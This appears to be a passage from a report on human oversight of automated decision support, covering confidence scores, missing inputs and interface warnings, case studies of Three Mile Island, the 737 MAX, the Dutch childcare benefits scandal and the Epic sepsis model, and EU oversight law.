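A prediction set helps more when the operator can check the answers in it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) compares a simulated expert, who picks the right answer whenever it is in the set, with a simulated guesser, who picks from the set at random. If a set of four answers contains the right one 98% of the time, the expert will be right 98% of the time and the guesser about 25%. Real operators would presumably fall between these extremes.

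The guarantee holds on average over many possible collections of past cases, but a hospital has only one. With 19 past cases and a 90% target, about one hospital in 12 would get lists that contain the right answer less than 80% of the time. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the usual guarantee may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on collections that are too small.

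Setting a limit on rare, severe errors takes still more data. To show with 95% confidence that an error happens in fewer than 5% of severe cases, a hospital needs 59 such cases with no errors. For 1%, it needs 299, and more if it tests several claims at once. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) could certify a 5% limit on severe errors in two of three medical-imaging settings. It could not certify a 1% limit in any of them, because there were too few cases to do so even with no errors.

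### High confidence with a missing input

A confidence score is computed from the inputs the system has. If two patients have the same recorded values, they get the same score, even if one patient's kidney test is from this morning and the other's is a year old. The score can therefore be no better than an average over both kinds of patient. If *s* is the share of them with old tests, the average is

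*p* = *s* · P(right | old test) + (1 − *s*) · P(right | recent test)

In the earlier example of automating confident cases, *s* was 5% and the two probabilities were 40% and 98%, which gives the displayed 95%. For a patient with an old test, the true probability is 40%, far below the pharmacist's threshold of 80%.

If a fault at the laboratory raises the share of old tests to 30%, *p* falls to about 81%. The display still shows 95% because the recorded values look the same as before. Recalibrating the display to 81% would make it correct on average, but the pharmacist would still follow every recommendation, including those for patients with old tests.

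A wrong value can even raise a model's confidence score. If a child-welfare model assigns its highest confidence scores to predictions about families with no earlier reports, a record that wrongly shows none will make the prediction look more certain. A variable the system never had cannot affect the confidence score, however important it is to the case.

In the vehicle experiment, some of the aid's wrong recommendations came from overlooking a relevant factor, such as rain on a vehicle's route. The researchers assigned the confidence labels themselves, and they labeled 80% of the wrong recommendations "somewhat confident". A real system that had overlooked the rain could not have accounted for it when computing its confidence. If calibrated labels brought no net benefit in that experiment, one should expect less from confidence that a system computes without the missing input.

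### Flags, timestamps and out-of-range warnings

The score cannot reveal these faults, so the interface needs to show separate information about the inputs. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper by Marusich, Files and colleagues, proposes describing uncertainty by its source and kind, for example as corrupt, incomplete or inconsistent data. This is more useful to an operator than one overall percentage because it suggests what to check, but the paper does not test the proposal.

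Different faults need different warnings:

| Fault | What could reveal it | What could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| No kidney result, so the software assumes a normal one | A missing-data flag | A confidence score |
| A kidney result from last year | The date of the test | A missing-data flag |
| An adult's weight entered as 7 kg | An out-of-range warning | A timestamp |
| A failed query that returns zero earlier reports | A query-error flag, or a comparison with the original records | An out-of-range warning |
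| A variable the system never uses | A list of the variables it does use | All of the above |

A missing-data flag would not have caught Allegheny's false zeros. If the database had stored "unknown" when a query failed, the screen could have shown that value.

An out-of-range warning compares a case with those the model learned from. The comparison has to combine variables, because a weight of 7 kg is normal for a baby but not for a 50-year-old. The warning is useful for unusual cases, such as unfamiliar icing conditions, but it is unlikely to flag a family whose data contains a false zero, because that family resembles thousands of ordinary ones.

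Timestamps let operators judge how much an input's age matters. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, a study of an aviation weather-risk display, used radar images that were always 15 minutes old, which the researchers list as a limitation. A storm moving at 40 km/h travels 10 km in that time. A pilot can allow for this movement if the delay is constant or shown on the screen, but not if it varies without her knowledge.

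Flagging out-of-date tests can be valuable even when the software's confidence stays the same. Suppose the software recommends the standard dose for 1,000 patients at 95% confidence, and 50 of the recommendations are wrong. Fifty patients have out-of-date tests, and 30 of the wrong recommendations are for them. Following a wrong recommendation counts as a loss of 4, and overriding a correct one counts as a loss of 1. If the pharmacist follows every recommendation, the loss is 200. If she overrides the 50 flagged recommendations, she still follows 20 wrong ones and overrides 20 correct ones, so the loss is 100.

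A flag that appears too often loses this value. If it marked every test more than a week old, it might cover 400 patients, including the 50. About 91% of the flagged recommendations would then be right, and by the threshold rule she should follow them all. Showing the test date would avoid this, since she could still pick out the tests from last year.

The system can also withhold its output, as Allegheny's did when it had too little information. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that software always gives an answer and never indicates that it is unable to. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* describes an alternative, a hypothetical system that monitors a pilot's brain activity, eyes and heart. Before using an estimate, the system checks that the required inputs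 are present and credible. When head movements spoil the brain recording, it discards that input and continues only because its designers have already validated a version without it. Confidence figures should be validated in the same way, since a figure validated with kidney results may not hold without them.

Operators may still overlook such information. In half of their missions, the students choosing vehicles saw a chart of the factors the aid had considered, which left out any factor it had missed. The chart raised d′ from about 1.8 to 2.15, mainly because students accepted more correct advice. They rejected 73% of wrong advice with the chart and 72% without it. An explicit message, like the red one in the apartment experiment, might have worked better, because an empty space on a chart is easy to miss.

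Operators may keep relying on a system out of habit even after a clear warning. Marusich and colleagues report that people's trust tends to lag behind changes in a system's reliability. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026), a review of six studies, found that after a system made errors, people's reliance on it did not always fall as much as their stated trust. None of the six studies formally measured whether reliance matched the system's accuracy over time.

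## Four cases in which the operator was not shown what mattered

Accidents and scandals show how training, deadlines and official policy affect what an operator can do with a display. They cannot show how often operators catch a hidden fault, because inquiries mostly examine the faults that nobody stopped in time. In an experiment, researchers can choose what to hide and compare people who see it with people who don't, but accidents and scandals allow no such comparison.

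The four cases come from a nuclear plant, an airliner, a benefits office and hospital wards. For each, it is useful to know what the system registered, what the operator saw, what other evidence was available, whether there was time to override the system, and what investigators concluded.

### Three Mile Island: a lamp that showed the signal

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, several water pumps stopped in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for two hours and 22 minutes. This account comes from the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the official US inquiry.

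A lamp in the control room showed that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The decisive input was the valve's position, which the lamp did not show.

The plant had installed the lamp because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. The signal and the valve's position match as long as the valve works, so the lamp would have seemed reliable in everyday use. They differ only when the valve sticks, which is the failure the lamp was installed to reveal.

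The operators had plenty of other evidence that water was escaping:

| Time | What the instruments or equipment showed | How the operators responded |
|---|---|---|
| First minutes | Pressure falling while the water level in the pressurizer rose | Concluded that the system had too much water |
| First two hours | High temperature in the drain pipe below the valve | Blamed an old leak and leftover heat |
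| 4:11 | Alarm for high water in the containment building's sump | Did not recognise a leak |
| 4:20 | More neutrons than normal in the core | Did not recognise that steam was displacing water |
| Before 4:39 | More than six feet of water in the sump | Stopped the sump pumps because they did not know where the water came from |
| After 5:00 | Violent shaking in the pumps that moved water through the reactor | Shut the pumps down to protect them |

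Their explanation for the hot pipe was understandable. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve, but a small leak had kept the pipe at about 198°F in normal operation. The shift supervisor expected some extra heat because the valve had opened briefly. He remembered a reading of around 230°F during the accident, but the recorded temperature reached 285°F. The pipe would cool after a brief opening but stay hot if the valve were still open, so a graph of the temperature over half an hour might have been more useful to them than any single reading.

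The rising water level in the pressurizer did more to mislead the operators. The pressurizer is a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water. Steam forming in the reactor was pushing water up into this tank while the reactor itself was running short. The operators had learned never to let the system fill up completely, and when they saw the level rise, they thought this was about to happen. The level reading was accurate, but it no longer indicated how much water covered the core.

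Two emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. An operator shut one down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. This was a false override, because the reactor needed the water. The commission found that if he had left the pumps alone, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open. So the operators could have prevented the disaster without knowing the valve's position if they had interpreted the falling pressure correctly.

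They could also stop the leak by closing a backup valve on the same line. They closed it at 6:22 a.m., but the commission could not establish whose idea it was. An engineer from the reactor's supplier had asked about the backup valve on a conference call. One operator testified that a supervisor from the next shift suggested closing it, and that the crew could think of nothing else to do.

Something similar had happened at the Davis-Besse plant in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open, the water level rose as the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency water. They closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at only 9% power, so there were no serious consequences. Two crews at different plants had made the same mistake, which suggests the problem lay in what operators had learned. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors,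 asked for clear new instructions 13 months before the accident at Three Mile Island, but operators never received any.

Other investigations called operator error the fundamental cause. The commission agreed that the operators could have kept the incident minor, but it put more weight on poor training, confusing procedures and the failure to pass on earlier warnings. It also criticised the control room, where more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident and the crew could not silence the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that listed alarms ran more than an hour late.

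One commissioner, Thomas Pigford, added in a separate statement that the plant's instruments could measure enough to diagnose the fault. In his view, the control room displayed only part of the instruments' range, sometimes badly. The operators also had no written procedure for tracing the readings step by step to the cause.

The inquiry found a similar weakness in how regulators thought about operators. One senior official described a belief that "the operator was a force for good", and that a safety analysis that ignored him would therefore err on the side of caution. This reasoning holds only if operators never make things worse, but at Three Mile Island they switched off a working safety system.

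### The 737 MAX: one sensor and no alert

The crew at Three Mile Island had over two hours to find the stuck valve, but the pilots of Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, had less than 12 minutes. According to flight recorder times given in AirInsight (2019), the aircraft left the ground in Jakarta at 23:20:16 UTC on 28 October 2018, and the recording ended at 23:31:54. All 189 people on board died. A second MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed on 10 March 2019.

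Both crews were fighting an automated function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It was meant to help prevent a stall by pushing the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, became too high. MCAS was not decision support in the strict sense, because it acted without the pilots' approval, but the pilots had to decide whether to stop it.

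On the Lion Air flight, MCAS, the software controlling the stabilizer (the movable horizontal surface on the tail), received a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. A second sensor provided evidence of the fault, but MCAS did not use it. The pilots' website Code7700 explains that each of the two flight computers could access the other's data, but the design did not allow it to use that data.

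An "AOA DISAGREE" alert should have warned the pilots that the sensors gave different readings, but Boeing had not enabled it correctly, and it did not work on many aircraft, including this one. The company discovered the problem in 2017 but did not plan to fix it until 2020. In PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*, the head of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee also says that neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training included information about MCAS. The crew could feel the nose going down and see conflicting instrument readings, but they did not know about a system that could link the two.

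Pilots could interrupt MCAS by pressing the electric trim switches, and both crews did. A checklist for a "runaway stabilizer", one that moves when it should not, told them to use cutout switches if trimming did not stop the movement. But MCAS stopped when the pilots trimmed and later started again, so it may not have looked like the continuous runaway they had learned to recognise.

A crew had dealt with the fault the previous day, but their success may have depended largely on luck. The Independent reports that when the same aircraft malfunctioned on that earlier flight, a third pilot travelling on the flight deck helped resolve the problem. He was not flying the aircraft, which may have made it easier for him to think. The airline kept the aircraft in service. Its faulty sensor was a secondhand part that nobody had properly tested before installation.

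The missing alert may have mattered most between those two flights. According to World of Aviation, the Indonesian report lists the missing alert as a contributing factor in the crash. Without it, the earlier crew could not report that the sensors disagreed, and the maintenance staff lacked an important clue. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* notes that Boeing maintained the alert was not essential to flying the aircraft. Boeing may have been right about the last 12 minutes, because the alert would not have mentioned MCAS and would have given a busy crew one more thing to read. But a mechanic with a night to work on the aircraft could have used it to find the bad sensor.

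The investigators also criticised the assumptions that pilots would respond correctly if MCAS misfired, which were part of the reason Boeing and its regulators had accepted a single sensor. These assumptions followed industry guidelines but proved wrong. The pilots were in effect the sensor's backup, although nobody had told them that MCAS existed.

Boeing then changed the system itself. In a statement carried by theSkimm, the company said that MCAS would now turn on only if both sensors agreed, and would activate only once. If each sensor reads far too high on one flight in 100,000, MCAS will misfire that often when it relies on one sensor. Requiring both to agree would cut this to roughly one flight in 10 billion, provided the sensors fail independently. A shared cause, such as the same maintenance mistake on both sides, would make that figure much too optimistic. MCAS would also be unavailable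 on about one flight in 50,000, because the software can detect that the sensors disagree but not which one is wrong.

The limit on activation helps the pilot more. Under the old design, MCAS could push the nose down again after she corrected it. With a single activation, her correction lasts even if she doesn't know why the nose dropped. The redesign therefore makes oversight easier mainly by giving the operator more control and reducing what she has to detect.

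### Dutch childcare benefits: a score and a harsh policy

The third case, a scandal that brought down the Dutch government, unfolded far more slowly and harmed many more people. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that the Dutch tax authorities used to score childcare benefit applications for the risk that they were inaccurate. Officials reviewed high-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) says that the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. Most came from low-income families, and ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately.

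One of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". In Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021), Amnesty says using this input gave non-Dutch applicants higher risk scores and amounted to racial profiling.

The officials who reviewed high-scoring applications reportedly did not learn why the scores were high. They presumably had the application itself and could ask the parents for documents, which would have let them check whether a particular claim contained a mistake. But they could not tell from an individual file which similar applications the model had not flagged.

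A hypothetical example shows why this matters. Suppose that 5% of applications contain a mistake, regardless of the applicant's nationality. The model selects 3% of citizens and 23% of non-citizens for review, and the officials review every selected file perfectly:

| | Citizens | Non-citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Applications with a mistake | 4,500 | 500 |
| Applications selected for review | 2,700 | 2,300 |
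| Mistakes that officials find | 135 | 115 |
| Share of all applicants with a mistake found | 0.15% | 1.15% |

Non-citizens are nearly eight times as likely as citizens to have a mistake found, although they make no more mistakes and the officials treat every file alike. Showing the officials each complete application would not change this. They would need to see the selection rates for both groups, or someone else would have to check them.

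The pattern could also reinforce itself. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), an FAQ about its report, describes the model as a self-learning algorithm. In the example, non-citizens submit 10% of the applications but account for 46% of the mistakes found. A model that learned from those totals without adjusting for how many people officials had checked in each group would rate non-citizens as riskier.

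Telling officials the reasons for a score might have exposed the use of nationality sooner, if one of them had recognised it as discrimination and reported it. But an official might also have taken "not a Dutch citizen" as a reason to search harder for fraud. The experiments on explanations make this second possibility hard to dismiss.

The model was only one part of the scandal. In its press statement, Amnesty International attributes the false accusations to the model's design, but in its answers it more carefully calls the model a small but important part of the affair. The enforcement policy was at least as important. The tax authorities could demand that parents repay a whole year's benefit for a minor mistake, such as missing proof of a small payment.

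The harm to an average applicant depends on three things: the chance that the model selects her, the chance that the official then finds a fault, and the penalty. Suppose a parent receives €8,000 and cannot prove that she was entitled to €200 of it. Using the figures from the example, the average loss per non-citizen applicant is:

| Selection | Repay everything (€8,000) | Repay only the disputed amount (€200) |
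|---|---|---|
| Biased, 23% selected | €92.00 | €2.30 |
| Equal, 5% selected | €20.00 | €0.50 |

Removing the bias reduces the loss by a factor of 4.6, while changing the penalty reduces it by a factor of 40. These figures are invented. They leave out the distress of an accusation and cover only real mistakes, although the authorities accused many people falsely. But in this example, even an official with all the facts could ruin a family by applying the harsher policy correctly.

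### The Epic sepsis score: a warning based partly on the clinician's own suspicion

Hospital staff who receive a sepsis alert have far more freedom to disagree with it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can make organs fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of treatment delay to a 4% rise in mortality. Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with patient-record software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

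The first version used antibiotics as one of its predictors. Clinicians usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the score was partly based on their own suspicions. Suppose that 100 patients are about to develop sepsis and that clinicians have already given 60 of them antibiotics. The model flags 54 of those 60 and 12 of the other 40. It has caught 66% of all the cases, but only 30% of those that no clinician had noticed.

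A clinician who does not know that antibiotics raise the score can also mislead herself by ordering them as a precaution and then taking the resulting rise as confirmation. Her error is similar to that of the radiologist who counted the same shadow twice, except that she created the second piece of "evidence" herself.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in independent tests of the first version. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and 0.47 is slightly worse than chance.

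In 2022, Epic released a revised version that hospitals can adjust to their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Both versions scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Clinicians received alerts triggered by the new version's scores but did not see the old version's scores.

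The new version did better on every measure at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To compare the sites, the researchers chose for each the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | AUC | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
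| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

A score of 20 would trigger an alert at this level in Michigan but not at the other three. A clinician who changed hospitals would have to relearn what the scores meant.

Most alerts would still be false. Of every 1,000 patients in the Michigan data, about 41 developed sepsis. At the 60% setting, the model would flag about 25 of them, miss 16, and flag about 163 patients who did not develop it. To find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours of an alert, staff at the four systems would have to evaluate between 21 and 35 alerts. At five minutes per evaluation, that would take between 1 hour 45 minutes and almost 3 hours. It could well be worth the time, but staff who see so many false alerts may start to dismiss them quickly.

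Wong and colleagues also tested whether the new version could flag sepsis before clinicians began to test for or treat it. They counted only predictions made before staff first ordered antibiotics, a body-fluid culture, or a test for lactate, which can signal sepsis. The AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When the model correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first of these orders, depending on the site. The old version performed poorly in the same comparison. This is good evidence that the revised score often contains information that clinicians have not yet acted on.

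The new version still draws partly on what staff do, since its inputs include medication and procedures as well as laboratory results and vital signs. A display showing which of these had raised the score would help a clinician. She would have a reason to go to the bedside if an alert came mainly from a new blood result, but could give the alert less weight if it came mainly from a drug she had just ordered. The validation did not test such a display.

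A low score can also mislead. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, because they vary too much. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. For them, showing "no reliable score yet" would be much safer than showing a low number.

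The real accuracy may also be somewhat lower than these figures. The researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, and an alert could prompt a clinician to place those orders. Sepsis rates did not rise after the new version came into use, so this effect was probably small. But patients with untreated sepsis do not appear in the data. The study also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

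According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one.

### Which failures a better display could have prevented

A complete display would have made a different amount of difference in each case:

| Case | Other evidence within reach | Time for an override | Likely effect of showing the missing information |
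|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Several signs of a leak | More than two hours | Would probably have prevented the damage if operators had noticed it early |
| 737 MAX | Conflicting instruments and the movement of the aircraft | Less than 12 minutes | Would have helped the mechanics; uncertain for the pilots |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Probably the application and the parents' documents | No emergency | Could have exposed the discrimination, but not softened the penalties |
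| Epic sepsis score | The patient, the records and further tests | Often hours | Would show whether an alert was news, but not make it more accurate |

The display comes closest to explaining the whole failure at Three Mile Island. The commission thought that the accident would have remained minor if the operators had realised that the valve was open and had closed the backup valve. A lamp connected to the valve itself would have shown them within seconds that it was open, without their having to infer it from a hot pipe or a flooded sump.

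Even there, an accurate light might not have been enough. Two other lights correctly showed that valves in the emergency water supply to the steam generators were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one and an operator overlooked the other, so nobody opened the valves for eight minutes. Although the delay had no significant effect on the outcome, it shows that operators can miss an accurate light among a hundred alarms.

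The right information also would not have helped as much later on. The crew closed the backup valve at 6:22 but did not turn the emergency pumps back up for almost another hour, and then ran them for only 18 minutes. By 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the core was above the water. The leak had stopped, but the operators still did not understand that the reactor was short of water. Unlike a better lamp, which would have corrected only the first mistake, better training would have protected them from both.

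On the 737 MAX, neither a display showing that the sensors disagreed nor training on MCAS would have been a safe remedy by itself. Pilots who saw the disagreement would still have needed to know that MCAS depended on one of the sensors, and even trained pilots would have had to recognise MCAS while it was pushing the nose down. The previous day's crew managed without either, but they had a third pilot. Allegheny's screeners, by contrast, could open a family's records before deciding, and their software did not act while they read.

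The Dutch officials needed authority more than information. An official who knew why a score was high could have cleared a blameless family, but if she found a trivial mistake, she would also have needed permission to ask for €200 instead of €8,000. With the sepsis score, the clinician already has the authority to disregard the alert and can examine the patient herself. But she must check dozens of alerts to find one case of sepsis, and a fuller explanation on the screen would shorten each check without reducing the number of false alerts.

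## What the law requires the operator to be able to see

A clinician who receives a sepsis alert may disregard it, and she can examine the patient to decide whether she should. A law on human oversight could guarantee her the power to disregard the alert, an explanation of it, or access to the patient data behind it. Granting one of these does not grant the others. One way to compare such laws is to apply each to a benefits officer whose screen shows only a risk score of 0.5 and buttons to accept or override it.

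### Override power in Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what kinds of help they could get. A clerk asked each person a set of questions and typed in the answers, and the software calculated the profile. Clerks could change a profile they thought was wrong, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. It suggested that they lacked time, feared trouble with their supervisors and believed the software was objective.

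Nobody had a list of the wrong profiles, so the low rate of changes does not prove that clerks missed many errors. But if 10% of the profiles were wrong, clerks corrected at most a tenth of the errors, even if every change they made was right. They could have corrected half the errors only if the software was wrong less than 2% of the time, which would be a low error rate for a questionnaire.

The clerks also knew the answers that went into the profile, because they had typed them in, so hidden answers cannot explain why they intervened so rarely. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because of the legal basis for collecting the data, not the clerks' oversight. The government abolished the system the following year.

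### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires more than the power to override a system. It bans some uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in credit scoring, education and public services. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system, from the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 13*, which gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. The instructions need to cover the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", and specifications for the input data only "when appropriate".

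All of this describes the system in general. A hospital might learn from the instructions for its dosing software that the software needs a kidney test less than a month old, but the pharmacist would not learn from them that her patient's test is from last year.

Article 14 is about the people who oversee the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated on the same date, the provider must deliver the system in a way that enables them to do five things:

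| Paragraph 4 | What the operator must be able to do | What this guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions | Knowledge of the system, and perhaps access to inputs |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Awareness of her own tendencies |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Some form of explanation |
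| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Override power |
| (e) | Stop the system safely | Power to interrupt |

None of the five mentions the input values for the current case. A court could still read point (a) as requiring some systems to show these values, because an operator can't detect malfunctions without information that reveals them. If a faulty query tells a child-welfare tool that a family has no earlier reports, the screener can detect the error only by seeing the zero and comparing it with the records. But the law requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could argue that analysts are better placed to find such faults, and the false zeros in Allegheny County would support that argument.

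Article 14 explicitly requires verification only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities.

A second reviewer helps only if the reviewers can see the evidence for a match. For example, if each reviewer can compare the two photographs and misses 30% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9%. If they instead see only the words "match found", and each rejects 5% of matches on a vague suspicion, together they will stop about 10% of false matches and about 10% of true ones.

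The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If a deployer controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Allegheny's false zeros would fit awkwardly under this rule, because the number of earlier reports is clearly relevant but was wrong. The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, covers this better because it requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. Neither rule requires anyone to show the data to the operator.

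Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, just before the duties were due to start, and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to a summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For systems built into products or serving as their safety components, the date is 2 August 2028, according to VdA, another law firm.

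### A duty to make people aware of their bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that point (b) makes Article 14 the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticise it for requiring awareness of automation bias instead of measures to reduce it.

Laux and Ruschemeier's main objection is that Article 14 places the duty concerning awareness of automation bias on the provider alone. Automation bias depends partly on the interface, which the provider controls, and partly on workload, training, accountability and the working environment, which the deployer controls. A bank could buy software with an excellent warning about automation bias and then give each loan officer 200 applications a day. Laux and Ruschemeier argue for reading the deployer's duty to train and support overseers as covering automation bias, although Article 26 does not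 mention it.

They also fear that providers will try to meet the duty by simply telling operators that the bias exists. The experiments on checking give some reason for this fear. In the personnel-selection experiment, a written warning did not measurably improve people's choices, whereas in the Berlin life-support simulation, seeing the aid fail once made participants much less likely to follow a later false diagnosis. A provider that added a paragraph to the manual and one that supplied a set of realistic failures for training might both claim to have raised awareness, but the second would probably improve oversight more.

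Warnings could also make operators too distrustful of the system. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider might encourage this distrust to protect itself. The deployer and the people affected would then bear the consequences when operators wrongly override the system.

The duty is hard to enforce because one bad decision rarely shows that the operator was biased. She may have weighed the evidence and still made a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might examine the operator's instructions or check the time stamps on her decisions. A time stamp showing that she spent four seconds on a file would suggest that she did not weigh the evidence, but an operator could also spend four minutes on a file without taking in what she read.

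Often there is also no agreed right answer against which to judge her decision. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer and others, a provider of recruitment software treats a result as fair if the selection rate for women is at least 80% of the rate for men. The software then invites three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. The overseer might reasonably let this stand, since inviting one more woman would raise the ratio to 100%, and EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's threshold. A court would struggle to tell whether she had deferred to the software or made a sensible judgment.

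Some decision support may escape these rules. A system in a high-risk area can avoid the high-risk label if its provider judges that it poses no significant risk, for example because it does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can give even a "supporting" system a decisive influence, and that no authority checks the provider's judgment in advance. However, the Act as adopted in 2024 does not allow this exception for systems that profile people, so a score for an individual borrower or benefit claimant would usually remain high-risk, provided the software counts as AI.

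Technical standards may eventually make the duty more concrete. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. They consider empirical tests of each oversight scheme ideal, but too costly to require everywhere. A European standard on transparency and human oversight was still a draft when Serbia's standards institute (ISS) approved a project to adopt it (*prSRPS EN 18229-3*, 2026). A draft published by DIN, the German standards body, lists a clause on "Automation bias and human factors" in its contents.

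### Article 22 and the reviewer who considers everything

The GDPR has applied since 2018, so for now it matters more than the AI Act. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

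Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. Organisations therefore have a reason to add a human reviewer, and regulators have to decide whether the reviewer's involvement is meaningful. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, the reviewer's oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

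Taken literally, the guidelines' phrase "all the relevant data" would include every decisive input, which is more than either article of the AI Act requires. But the guidelines interpret the law and are not binding. They also cannot help when nobody in the organisation knows a variable is missing.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, suggests that organisations ask whether reviewers can see the data the algorithm used, whether they have further information, and whether they can correct or add to the data. In one example, an address field is empty because the person's address is protected. An algorithm might treat the gap as suspicious, but a reviewer who can see the field and contact the person can find out why it is blank.

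The document questions the value of bare scores. It gives "a risk score of 0.5" as an example of abstract data, because the number does not show what it is based on or how it compares with other scores. It also notes that showing hundreds of data points would overwhelm a reviewer, and that more human judgment can bring in more human prejudice. So it leaves organisations to work out what each decision requires.

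Oversight also fails when the operator can see an error but can't correct it. In another of its examples, monitoring software emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person, but nobody has told her how to change anything in the system.

The authority proposes mixing the people an algorithm has selected with randomly chosen people it did not select. Reviewers then cannot assume that everyone on their list is suspicious. If they find as many mistakes in the random files as in the selected ones, they also have evidence that the selection was poor, which no single file could give them. This would have been useful in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

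The authority published its final guidance in July 2025, after the consultation. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the guidance requires reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. Respondents to the consultation had pointed out that this can be difficult. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that they described some algorithms as virtually impossible for a reviewer to follow and asked whether the guidance would have regulatory force.

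The authority has been more permissive about the step before review. A Dutch government answer to parliament, published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), summarises the authority's advice on selection tools used by the tax, benefits and customs services. These services may select people for attention without a specific legal basis if, among other conditions, they use the result only to decide whether to make enquiries, and any consequences follow only after meaningful human handling. The advice protects claimants against penalties that no human has considered, but gives them less protection against biased selection like that in the childcare benefits scandal.

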